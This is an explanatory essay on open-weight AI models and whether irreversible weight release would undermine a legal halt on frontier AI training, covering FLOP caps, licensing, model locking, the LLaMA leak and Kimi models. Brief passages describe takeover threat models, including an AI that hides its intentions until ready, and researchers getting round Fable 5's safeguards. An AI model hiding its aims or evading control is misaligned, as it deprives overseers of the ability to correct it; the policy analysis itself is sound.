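# Open-weight AI models and the case for a halt: why irreversible release matters to pause advocates

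## What open weights are and what a halt would stop

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model behaves. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets others use the model only through a service.

Some people want governments to halt the development of more capable general AI by law or treaty, and some of them also want limits on publishing weights. Many others favour such limits because criminals can misuse open models. The argument based on a halt is separate and concerns what people could still do with the models already in circulation once new training stops.

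*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) divides a model into training data, code and weights, and points out that many releases advertised as open include only the weights. Without the data and code, outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they can still change it using the weights alone, so the weights are the component that matters to a halt.

### Downloading a model and using one as a service

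Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro model both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model in October 2026, available through an app, a coding tool and an API (a connection through which other companies' software can use it), and promised the weights by 4 November. The weights are now on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models.

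A customer of the service sends text to Moonshot's computers and gets an answer back. This costs $2 per million tokens (words or parts of words) sent and $10 per million received, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot can log the traffic, refuse requests, alter the model or close the account. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model on their own or rented machines, and Moonshot sees none of it. The licence lets them modify the model and pass it on, under two commercial conditions. Companies that sell access to the model and bill more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement, and very large products must display the model's name.

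*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, describes the same tradeoff. Developers who publish weights let others adapt the model beyond its original purpose, but give up control over its use and the ability to see how it is used. The line between open and closed models is not perfectly sharp, since some closed developers let customers adjust a model through the API, though the adjusted weights stay on the developer's servers.

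### How developers make and run a model

Pre-training comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, a program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable, and the cycle repeats. Companies rarely publish the details, but the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi did in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six models released together with their data and code. For the largest model, the team made 450,000 adjustments, each on about 34 million tokens, for a total of 15.1 trillion tokens.

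Moonshot did this work for Kimi K3, from which it later made K3.1 Pro. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active for any one token. Moonshot has not disclosed the chips, tokens or chip-hours it used, as 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* notes, so nobody outside the company knows what the work cost.

A rough estimate is possible all the same. The usual unit is FLOP, floating-point operations, which is a count of arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb allows six FLOP per active weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. For the largest K2-Horizon model, with 23.6 billion active weights, that gives about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, converts such counts into money like this:

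cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × share of the peak reached × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch puts the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If the chips reach a third of that speed and rent for two dollars an hour, the K2-Horizon run takes 1.8 million chip-hours, or 75 days on a thousand chips, and costs about $3.6 million. If Moonshot used as many tokens for K3, that run would cost about $16 million and take eleven months on a thousand chips, on the same assumptions. These estimates exclude salaries, experiments and failed runs, and a different utilisation rate or rental price would change them considerably.

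Post-training is any further training after that. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checker scores the result, and training shifts the weights towards whatever succeeded. Fine-tuning, another form, uses a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks to change what the model does. Distillation trains a model on another model's outputs. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* raises the possibility that Moonshot used distillation for K3.

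K3.1 Pro is K3 with far more post-training, which Moonshot spread over hundreds of fields of work. In Agent Arena, a ranking that Arena compiles from real users' sessions, K3 did 0.9% better than the average model and K3.1 Pro did 5.1% better, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Moonshot also changed part of the model's internal design, so the extra training may not account for all of the gain.

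Moonshot has not given a cost for this stage either, but figures from other developers suggest that it can be cheap compared with pre-training. The reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek's 2025 open-weight model R1 cost about $294,000 in computing, according to a peer-reviewed account cited in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The K2 Team spent 13.3 days post-training its largest model, including fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens, about 2% of the pre-training total.

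Once a developer releases a model's weights, others can train it further. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the coding-software company Cursor took an earlier open model from Moonshot, Kimi K2.5, continued its pre-training on a large body of code, and then applied reinforcement learning.

Inference means running the finished model to get outputs, and whoever runs it pays each time. K3.1 Pro is hard to run because its weights fill about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed. IT之家 considers it practically impossible to run on a single machine with consumer graphics cards. On data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes of memory, such as those the K2 Team used, the compressed version needs at least ten chips and the full version at least forty. A company, a university or anyone who rents from a cloud provider could get that much hardware. Smaller open models need much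 less, and the smallest K2-Horizon model takes up 2.2 gigabytes and can run on a phone.

Scaffolding is software around a model, such as tools, memory, loops, or several copies that check one another's work. It does not change the weights. Moonshot reports, in figures reprinted by IT之家, that K3.1 Pro scored 51.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, and 70.0% on the same questions with tools. Anyone who can program can build scaffolding for closed or open models, using their own time and extra inference. The developer of a closed model, however, can cut off a user whose scaffolding worries it.

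Post-training and scaffolding can both bring out a model's latent capabilities, which are abilities that methods unknown or untried at its release can later draw out. Researchers sometimes measure such an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pre-training compute would have had to increase to produce the same improvement. If a new tool helps a model as much as five times the pre-training compute would have, the gain is five.

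### The strongest open-weight models in autumn 2026

On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, ranked Moonshot's K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models, with 46 points on an index of nine evaluations. Moonshot published the weights the following week, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Among models whose weights were public at the time of the ranking, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, tied for first at 32 points. The French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 at about the same time as Moonshot, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, too late for that ranking. Closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places overall, led by Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

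### What a halt, a training cap and a licensing regime would forbid

The term "halt advocates" covers groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), PauseAI and ControlAI. MIRI, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published a draft treaty in November 2025 under which the United States and China, and later other states, would stop work towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. PauseAI, a protest and lobbying movement, asks for a worldwide pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, lobbies lawmakers for a ban on superintelligence. The groups' main fear is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human interests and people can no longer stop it.

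A halt would stop the development of more capable general AI, and a "pause" is a halt that its supporters intend to be short. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty outlines what this might require. States would promise not to develop superintelligence or let anyone on their territory work towards it. They would ban training runs above a ceiling and move large clusters of AI chips into monitored sites. The draft measures clusters in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single H100 chip. States would also restrict research into methods that make training much cheaper or spread it over many locations. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal.

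One part of that package is a training cap, a legal limit on the computation that may be used to train a model. Developers may train any model they like under that limit. The cap does not cover scaffolding or the number of copies people run. Whether it covers post-training depends on how it is drafted, and MIRI proposes a separate, lower limit for post-training.

Under a licensing regime, developers need official permission to train or release a model above some threshold. PauseAI (2024) proposes an international agency, similar to the one for nuclear energy, that would approve large training runs and, after tests for dangerous capabilities, deployments. Its example of a large run is a model with one billion parameters (in practice, weights), which is low enough to include the K2 Team's phone model. MIRI's draft also has a licensing band below its outright ban, where a developer would have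 to hand over its code, data and estimated FLOP, then wait for on-site American and Chinese inspectors to agree.

Approval of deployments is the part that bears most directly on open weights, because publishing a model's weights is the only form of deployment that an agency could not suspend afterwards.

### Why the limits are in FLOP

The main reason is that a run's FLOP count can be calculated before the run begins. The developer has already chosen the number of weights and the amount of text, and the count follows from them by multiplication, as it did for K2-Horizon above. An inspector can do the same calculation from the plan and compare the result with the number of chips on site and the hours they run. The chips are fairly easy to track because most of them pass through a handful of companies. MIRI points to Nvidia, which designs them, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which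 makes the machines TSMC uses.

No one can test a model's capabilities until someone has trained it. In 2024, NTIA found too little evidence to decide for or against restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks. It conceded that proof of a danger might come only after developers had built or released the model. There may still be time to act then if the model is closed, but probably not if it is open.

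FLOP, though, is a rough measure of capability, and it becomes less accurate as training methods improve. PauseAI sets its limit at GPT-4, which covers any model with more than 10¹² parameters, more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter limit. The largest K2-Horizon model is well under both numerical limits, with 0.38 × 10¹² parameters and roughly a fifth of the FLOP, yet the K2 Team reports that it beats GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 OpenAI model, on one benchmark of tool use. Only the capability test would stop it, and that test depends on a forecast. MIRI proposes letting a technical body revise the thresholds as methods change, and restricting some of the research that makes training more efficient. Neither step changes the FLOP count of a model that is already public, however much its users improve it with scaffolding.

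Halt advocates who oppose open release argue that stopping new training would hold AI at its present level only if nobody could improve existing models, and that anyone with a model's weights can improve it out of regulators' sight. Nobody can take published weights back, so these advocates want limits on publication before developers release more capable models.

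## The argument against open release, step by step, and who makes it

The case that open release would undermine a halt has five premises.

1. Nobody can recall weights once a developer has released them.
2. People can later make a released model more capable with far less computation than its original training took.
3. A regime that licenses or caps large training runs does not catch this work.
4. The capability of models outside the regime therefore keeps rising during a halt.
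5. That rise could produce what the halt is there to prevent, or bring it much nearer.

The conclusion is that governments must limit release before capable weights circulate. This version of the argument is a reconstruction, since halt advocates have stated most of the steps but in separate documents. MIRI's draft treaty contains several of the steps but not the conclusion.

Even opponents of restrictions accept that release is irreversible. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by companies in defence of open-weight models, concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Dario Amodei, who runs the closed-model company Anthropic and did not sign, made the same point in a statement three days later.

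People disagree more about whether a released model can be improved cheaply. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* says people can drastically improve a model without retraining it, for example by having it reason step by step or adding software that lets it browse the web and send emails. The blogger Scott Alexander takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously but doubts this premise. His August 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, says that people who hold open weights today can use a model "but not improve upon it". He accepts that anyone can retrain a model to drop its safeguards, so he presumably means that outsiders cannot make it more capable than its developer did. Cursor's further training of Kimi K2.5 looks like a counterexample, at least for coding, though few people who download weights have a company's computing budget.

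Whether a regime covers such work depends on its wording. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), the full text of MIRI's draft, counts any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training and sets a separate ceiling for it. A plain cap on new models would miss that training. Scaffolding is harder to cover. The draft's definition of frontier methods excludes techniques that do not change a model's weights, such as prompting, so better scaffolding for a public model would probably stay legal.

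Capability outside the regime could rise even if no weights were public. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), progress in hardware and software will gradually weaken controls that rely on computing power, because reaching a given capability takes less hardware over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed has fallen threefold a year. Public weights speed this up further, because anyone who has them can skip pre-training.

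The last premise requires an estimate of where the danger begins, and nobody has a reliable one. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but they also worry about weaker systems that could automate much of AI research. Such systems could offset limits on hardware by finding more efficient training methods. A public model that was not superintelligent could therefore still shorten a halt if people outside the regime used it for research.

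### What a release limit adds to a training cap

If a cap works as intended, nobody trains a larger model than those that existed when it took effect, so nobody has a larger model to publish. A release limit then matters only for models published before the halt, closed models that someone publishes or steals during it, and models small enough to be legal.

A release limit that begins with the halt comes too late for models that are already public. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and they expect developers to have released the weights of many such models by the time a treaty takes effect. They do not think it feasible to stop people from using them. Only a limit adopted while large training runs were still legal could have kept those weights private. The argument is therefore mostly about what governments do now, since each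 strong open release before a halt gives outsiders a more capable model to start from.

The strongest models on the day a halt began would probably be closed. In October 2026 the best closed model led the best open-weight one by twelve points on Artificial Analysis's index. If a company published that closed model's weights a month into a halt, the best open-weight score would rise by those twelve points without any new training. A training cap does not forbid this, and neither does the training article in MIRI's draft, which requires developers to get approval before starting a large run but sets no rule on publishing the result.

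A thief who published stolen weights would cause the same jump. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy called model locking. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and the weights would work only in authorised facilities until an oversight body, such as a national regulator or a treaty organisation, issued a key. The design could require several parties to agree before anyone unlocked a model. Al Ramiah and colleagues, citing earlier work from MIRI, expect the hardware to take one to five years to develop. It would protect only the models trained on it. Today's closed models were trained on ordinary chips, so keeping them private during a halt would take a legal ban on publication and good security.

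MIRI's draft bans new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs alone. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years into the halt would produce a model as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, well above PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵. If MIRI's research restrictions and adjustable ceiling prevent this, models under the ceiling stay weak and publishing them does little harm. If they fail, developers can legally train dangerous models, and a ban on publishing them would leave most of the problem in place.

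The argument therefore supports limits on publishing the most capable open-weight models, starting before a halt and continuing through it, rather than a ban on all open-weight models. Whether such limits would be worth the drawbacks depends largely on how much time they would gain.

### Whether the halt fails or only ends sooner

The argument's strong conclusion is that open weights make a halt fail, because someone outside the regime builds what the halt was meant to prevent. Its weak conclusion is that a halt still delays the danger, but open weights shorten the delay.

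A worked example shows what separates them. Suppose danger begins at the capability that a training run 100 times larger than the best public model's would produce. Suppose also that outsiders' improvements to public models are worth a threefold increase in training computation each year. The gap of 100 is invented, and the threefold rate borrows the historical trend for new models, which may not apply to released ones. The time until a public model becomes dangerous is then

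years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

which gives about 4.2 years. If an earlier release limit had kept the best public model's run ten times smaller, the gap would be 1,000 and the time about 6.3 years, so the limit would have bought roughly two years. With a yearly gain of only 1.5, outsiders would need about 11 years from the larger model and 17 from the smaller one. Slow improvement makes public models less of a threat, but it also makes a lower starting point worth more time.

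The formula assumes that improvement has no limit. If fine-tuning and scaffolding could add at most a thirtyfold gain, outsiders would never close a hundredfold gap by those means, and public models would not shorten the halt directly. The strong conclusion needs evidence that gains after release are fast and large enough to reach the danger level. The weak conclusion needs less evidence, since a public model that helps outsiders with part of the work still saves them time.

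Advocates who expect to need a halt of decades have more reason to worry about open weights than those who would settle for a few years, because outsiders would have more time to improve public models. Scher and colleagues think the world may need decades to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably act as people intend. They say a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. On that view, a halt that open weights cut to four years would be worth having but could still fail. PauseAI has removed the word "temporary" from its public statement because some people thought it implied a short pause.

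Developers outside a halt could end it sooner, and they would not necessarily need public weights to do so. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They think the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere. Open weights are most likely to determine how long a halt lasts if it already covers nearly every country with the chips to train large models.

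### How the argument differs from worry about misuse

A model is a misuse risk if it can help a criminal do harm, often without modification. The halt argument also applies to models that are harmless today, because people could later turn them into something more dangerous, even without bad intentions. A university group that made a public model much better at AI research could weaken a halt as much as a hostile state could.

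The difference between the misuse argument and the halt argument affects which rules would help. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release addresses misuse fairly directly, but it would address the halt argument only if the testers also estimated what later fine-tuning and scaffolding could add.

Alexander makes a related distinction between misuse and takeover, based on warning signs. He expects criminals to do visible damage with open models well before they could do catastrophic damage, and governments to act once the visible damage occurs. An AI takeover might give no such warning, because a capable system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He therefore favours acting early against takeover, but waiting for visible damage before acting against misuse.

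The halt argument is about takeover, so under his own rule there is a case for acting on it early. He avoids that conclusion partly because he doubts outsiders can improve open models and partly because he expects the closed labs to see any danger several months ahead.

### What halt advocates have written about release

MIRI's draft treaty is the most detailed plan for a halt, but in MIRI's summary none of its fifteen articles restricts the publication of weights. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using public models, and rely on controls over later training, chips and research to stop those models becoming much more capable.

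Scher and colleagues come closest to the argument against open release when they explain why a halt should not wait. If someone trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures. This reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to a model with public weights, since its users could be anywhere, though Scher and colleagues do not draw that conclusion.

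MIRI also leaves release limits out of the steps it suggests on the way to a treaty. Those steps start with a promise by the United States and China not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and with domestic tracking of AI chips. Later steps include advance notice of major training runs and joint tests of ways to verify limits on training.

PauseAI's 2024 proposal comes closer. It doesn't mention open weights, but its proposed international agency would have to approve deployments, and publishing weights would presumably count as one. PauseAI also wants governments to consider limits on publishing more efficient training algorithms and runtime improvements, which include scaffolding. It argues that some runtime innovations "could drastically change what can be done with existing models", which is close to the premise that models can be improved cheaply.

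PauseAI also proposes making developers liable for crimes that people commit with their models, which would affect open-weight releases indirectly. A company that runs a closed model can reduce that liability by cutting off suspicious customers, but a company that has published its weights cannot.

In *Building the Pause Button*, PauseAI acknowledges that software is harder to control than chips because people can copy it so easily. It suggests that governments could enforce a ban on dangerous AI software much as they do for child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to make, distribute or possess. PauseAI is referring to the software used to train and run models, and does not propose this for weights. A similar ban on weights would go further than a limit on release, because people who had already downloaded a model would be breaking the law by keeping it. The ban would not retrieve those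 copies, but it might make companies and universities delete theirs.

Al Ramiah and colleagues make the clearest proposal for controlling release, which is model locking. One of the eight authors, Joep Meindertsma, is from PauseAI, and six of the others list themselves as independent. The authors defend model locking mainly as protection against theft and premature large-scale deployment. They do not present it as a way to stop people improving models during a halt, and they warn that it would not prevent a developer from misusing its own model internally.

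ControlAI directs its criticism at the closed labs. Its June 2026 article *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* repeats the group's call for a ban on superintelligence and objects to Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve other AI systems without human involvement. The article does not mention open weights, so it is not evidence of ControlAI's position on limiting their release.

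Alexander's impression of the wider movement fits these documents. He writes that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral on open weights and that he knows of none that makes opposing them central to its work, though he says he may have missed some. A few have proposed policies that would end open-weight models, but they treat this as a side effect. MIRI's proposed ceiling on training, for example, would stop new models at the scale of Kimi K3, both open-weight and closed.

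### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

The open letter of 24 July 2026 responded to a different debate, about whether the US government should restrict open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the trigger was the debut of Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the leading American models. Simon Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft led the effort and that the letter had 235 signatories. They include Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Meta, and OpenAI signed later.

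The signatories argue that open weights let organisations use advanced AI without training their own models or paying frontier prices for every task. They also say that open weights increase competition and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. On safety, they argue that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want the government to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a normal way of improving models.

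Microsoft and the letter's other signatories answer the point about irreversibility by saying that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. This addresses worries about cyberattacks but does little against the halt argument, because giving defenders better models does not stop the capability of public models from rising. The letter does not discuss a halt or loss of control. The signatories even present later improvement as a benefit of open weights, telling customers that they can build "self-improving models" and specialised capabilities of their own. That claim is advocacy, not a measurement, but it fits poorly with the view that nobody outside the labs can improve these models.

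In Anthropic's reply, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main concern is that authoritarian governments could build more powerful AI than the United States has, and he considers openness irrelevant to that because the most dangerous model might be one a government trains in secret. His secondary concerns are misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks and what he calls serious alignment problems. He says open-weight models may be riskier here because developers cannot easily apply safeguards to them, monitor their use or withdraw them. But he thinks banning American businesses from using them would not help, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to cause harm.

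Amodei proposed tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He wants the testing to apply worldwide, including in China. He rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might produce a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence could take years.

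Mandatory testing is the part of Anthropic's position that comes closest to a limit on release. Amodei justifies it by the risks a model poses when it is released, and he would rely on the tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous than closed ones. His statement does not call for a halt or address what outsiders might do with a model during one. The day after it appeared, he and more than 1,300 other AI company employees signed a separate letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Willison, they asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

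Amodei's complaint about distillation also weakens the case for focusing on weights. He says distillation takes much less computation than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. It needs only a model's outputs, so developers could distill closed models that stay in service during a halt. If distillation is as effective as he says, keeping weights private would slow the spread of capability but not stop it.

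In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya considers the worry about irreversible release reasonable, but expects capability to spread anyway through theft and better open alternatives. It says closed weights "may buy time" without changing the long-term outcome. That is a serious objection to closed weights as a permanent answer to misuse, but it has less force against halt advocates, because the purpose of a halt is to buy time. The firm also considers controls on chips, the approach MIRI takes, more enforceable than controls on software.

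### The political cost of a fight over open weights

Alexander's other objection is tactical. He describes the coalition behind open weights as strong and convinced that it is right, and he thinks people worried about superintelligence would use up all their political capital fighting it and still lose. He would rather they stated their predictions openly, waited for the first serious incidents to change governments' minds, and saved their influence for causes with no alternative. They could still support good policies that happened to harm open-weight models, as long as they admitted the harm. He also values open weights because they let people own their AI outright instead of using it on a company's terms.

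Alexander's reading of the politics is plausible. The letter has more than two hundred corporate signatories, and he could not identify anyone openly leading the other side. But he does not discuss a problem with waiting: if governments restrict open weights only after a disaster, the restriction will not reach models that are already public. That may be tolerable for misuse, because defenders will have had time to prepare for those models. During a halt, however, anyone working outside the regime would start from them. Waiting would do a halt very little harm if he is right that outsiders cannot improve these models, so his tactical advice depends heavily on that claim.

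A release limit would also have to begin before a halt to help it much. But Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so an American limit would mostly remove weaker American models and leave the strongest in circulation. An effective limit would need Chinese agreement, as the halt itself would. Campaigners who sought the limit first could spend years on it and still have to negotiate the halt with China afterwards.

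One way around this would be to include a release limit in the early stages of a US–Chinese agreement, alongside chip tracking and advance notice of training runs. A release limit would be easier to verify than most of the other measures, because publishing weights is a public act. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest watching the public releases of known labs as a check on model locking, and inspectors could enforce an ordinary ban on publication the same way, without access to a data centre.

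## What makes a release irreversible

The argument against open release starts from the premise that once a model's weights are published, no one, including the developer, can withdraw or update every copy, or stop a particular person from using one. The developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

This definition covers only copies of the weights. Closed models have lasting effects too, since no company can take back the answers and code its customers have already received. But a closed developer keeps the weights, so it can still withdraw the model, change it or refuse a customer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively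 and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a closed model, on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over what it considered a minor flaw.

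Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The new classifier applies to every user and blocks programmers' harmless requests more often than before.

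Anthropic can also act against individuals. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the company banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

The ability that had worried the government remained available after Fable was withdrawn. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Moonshot has published the weights of earlier and later Kimi models. The government could have pressed Moonshot to close a hosted service, but no order would have removed copies already on other people's machines.

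The suspension also helps explain why some users want a model that nobody can withdraw. Fable's customers lost access overnight because of an order that Anthropic says gave no specific details of the government's concern. Willison thinks the episode made it reasonable for the companies behind July's open letter to worry about restrictions on open models.

### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Weights can leak even when the developer didn't intend to publish them. On 24 February 2023 Meta offered researchers LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights. It approved applicants case by case under a noncommercial licence. A week later someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The link was a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another's computers instead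 of a central site. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* calls this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

Users soon posted copies on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, and Meta sent takedown requests. GitHub applied one notice from Meta (2023), dated 20 March, to a network of 403 linked repositories. This removed a lot of material from one site, but a torrent has no central host that can delete the file for everyone.

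In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the model was still available "to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". They argued that companies can update and control centralised models more effectively when people abuse them. They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API, or in a restricted environment of its own, instead of sending them the weights. Either would have let Meta withdraw access later. Once a developer sends weights to many outsiders, any one of them can publish the weights.

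### Cases that test the definition

If a thief keeps a stolen model secret, the developer loses only part of its control. It cannot update the stolen copy or cut off the thief, but everyone else still depends on its service. Police might seize the thief's machines, but they could not be sure they had found every copy. If the thief publishes the weights, the model is in the same position as LLaMA. Even a secret theft could matter a great deal during a halt if the thief were a government with enough chips to keep training the model.

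Deleting a released model quickly does not help much. In 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2, then removed it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and re-uploaded it elsewhere. Larger files give the developer only a little more time. The 1.4-terabyte compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes about three hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

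Sites such as Hugging Face can remove models that other people upload, which makes them harder to find. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose creator advertised it for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the same creator still had another version of GLM-5.3 on the site with its safeguards removed, and that other users offered similar models. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only one of them. A more determined site could remove more of these models, and fewer casual users would then find them, but people who already had the files would be unaffected.

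A developer might instead withdraw or tighten the licence, but this is often impossible for versions already published because some common open licences are irrevocable. Even a valid restriction needs someone to enforce it. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's open models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. Legal limits do affect organisations that governments can inspect. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, asked governments to clarify whether restrictions on Chinese AI also cover models that run on government computers. During a halt, such rules would mainly bind large companies and universities, which are among the outsiders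 best able to improve a model.

Size is a more serious obstacle. Northflank, a cloud company that helps customers run open models, says Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more AI chips for using Kimi K3 in production. Most people who want K3 therefore have to go through a hosting company, which can refuse them and is subject to government orders. For these users, a very large open model is a bit like a closed one with many suppliers. A host can easily stop offering a model. Stanford researchers took down Alpaca, a chatbot they had built from LLaMA, because of wrong answers and rising costs, though LLaMA itself stayed in circulation.

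Hosting companies are only a temporary point of control, though. Chips improve while the model's file stays the same size, and people can compress the model or use it to train a smaller one. A model that few people can run today therefore becomes easier to run each year, and the developer cannot undo the release. A halt that also controlled chips would keep such models hard to run for longer.

Publishing a training method is also irreversible, because nobody can make readers forget it. But using a pre-training method still requires paying for a training run, which a training cap can forbid. By contrast, readers can immediately apply a post-training method to models they already have. Publishing one can therefore raise the capability of every suitable open model at once, including models whose developers tested them long before the method existed.

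### What people can draw out of a model later

A model's weights stay the same after release, but people can get more out of them as methods improve. A safety test on release day measures only what testers know how to draw out then, so the developer has to decide whether to release the model without knowing everything it will later be able to do.

When Meta published the 405 billion weights of Llama 3 405B in July 2024, there was no public recipe for turning such a model into one that reasons at length before it answers. In February 2025, the paper s1 showed that fine-tuning a smaller model on 1,000 worked examples of reasoning could produce this behaviour. Anyone who had kept Llama 3 405B could then try the same thing cheaply, although applying the finding to Llama is an inference from the paper. Nobody testing Llama in July 2024 could have measured the result of this fine-tuning.

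The Llama example attracted little attention because DeepSeek had already published R1, a better open reasoning model that was much cheaper to run, in January 2025. Without R1, an upgraded Llama 3 405B might have become the strongest open reasoning model seven months after its release.

Some people concerned about open models favour banning the release of any model that can copy itself to new computers and adapt there without human help. This threshold is easy to explain and a developer could test for it, but a model that falls short of it on release day might cross it a year later, once closed laboratories have found a new training method and others have learned to copy it. Closed laboratories face the same uncertainty about their own models, except that they can retest an old model and withdraw it.

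An alternative is to judge a model by how much computation went into its pre-training, or by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text it has not seen. Both give some indication of what capabilities later methods might draw out, even if the model cannot yet do anything alarming. Perplexity would be hard to use in a law because legislators would struggle to connect a score with a danger. Computation is easier to write into a rule, as the proposals for training caps show.

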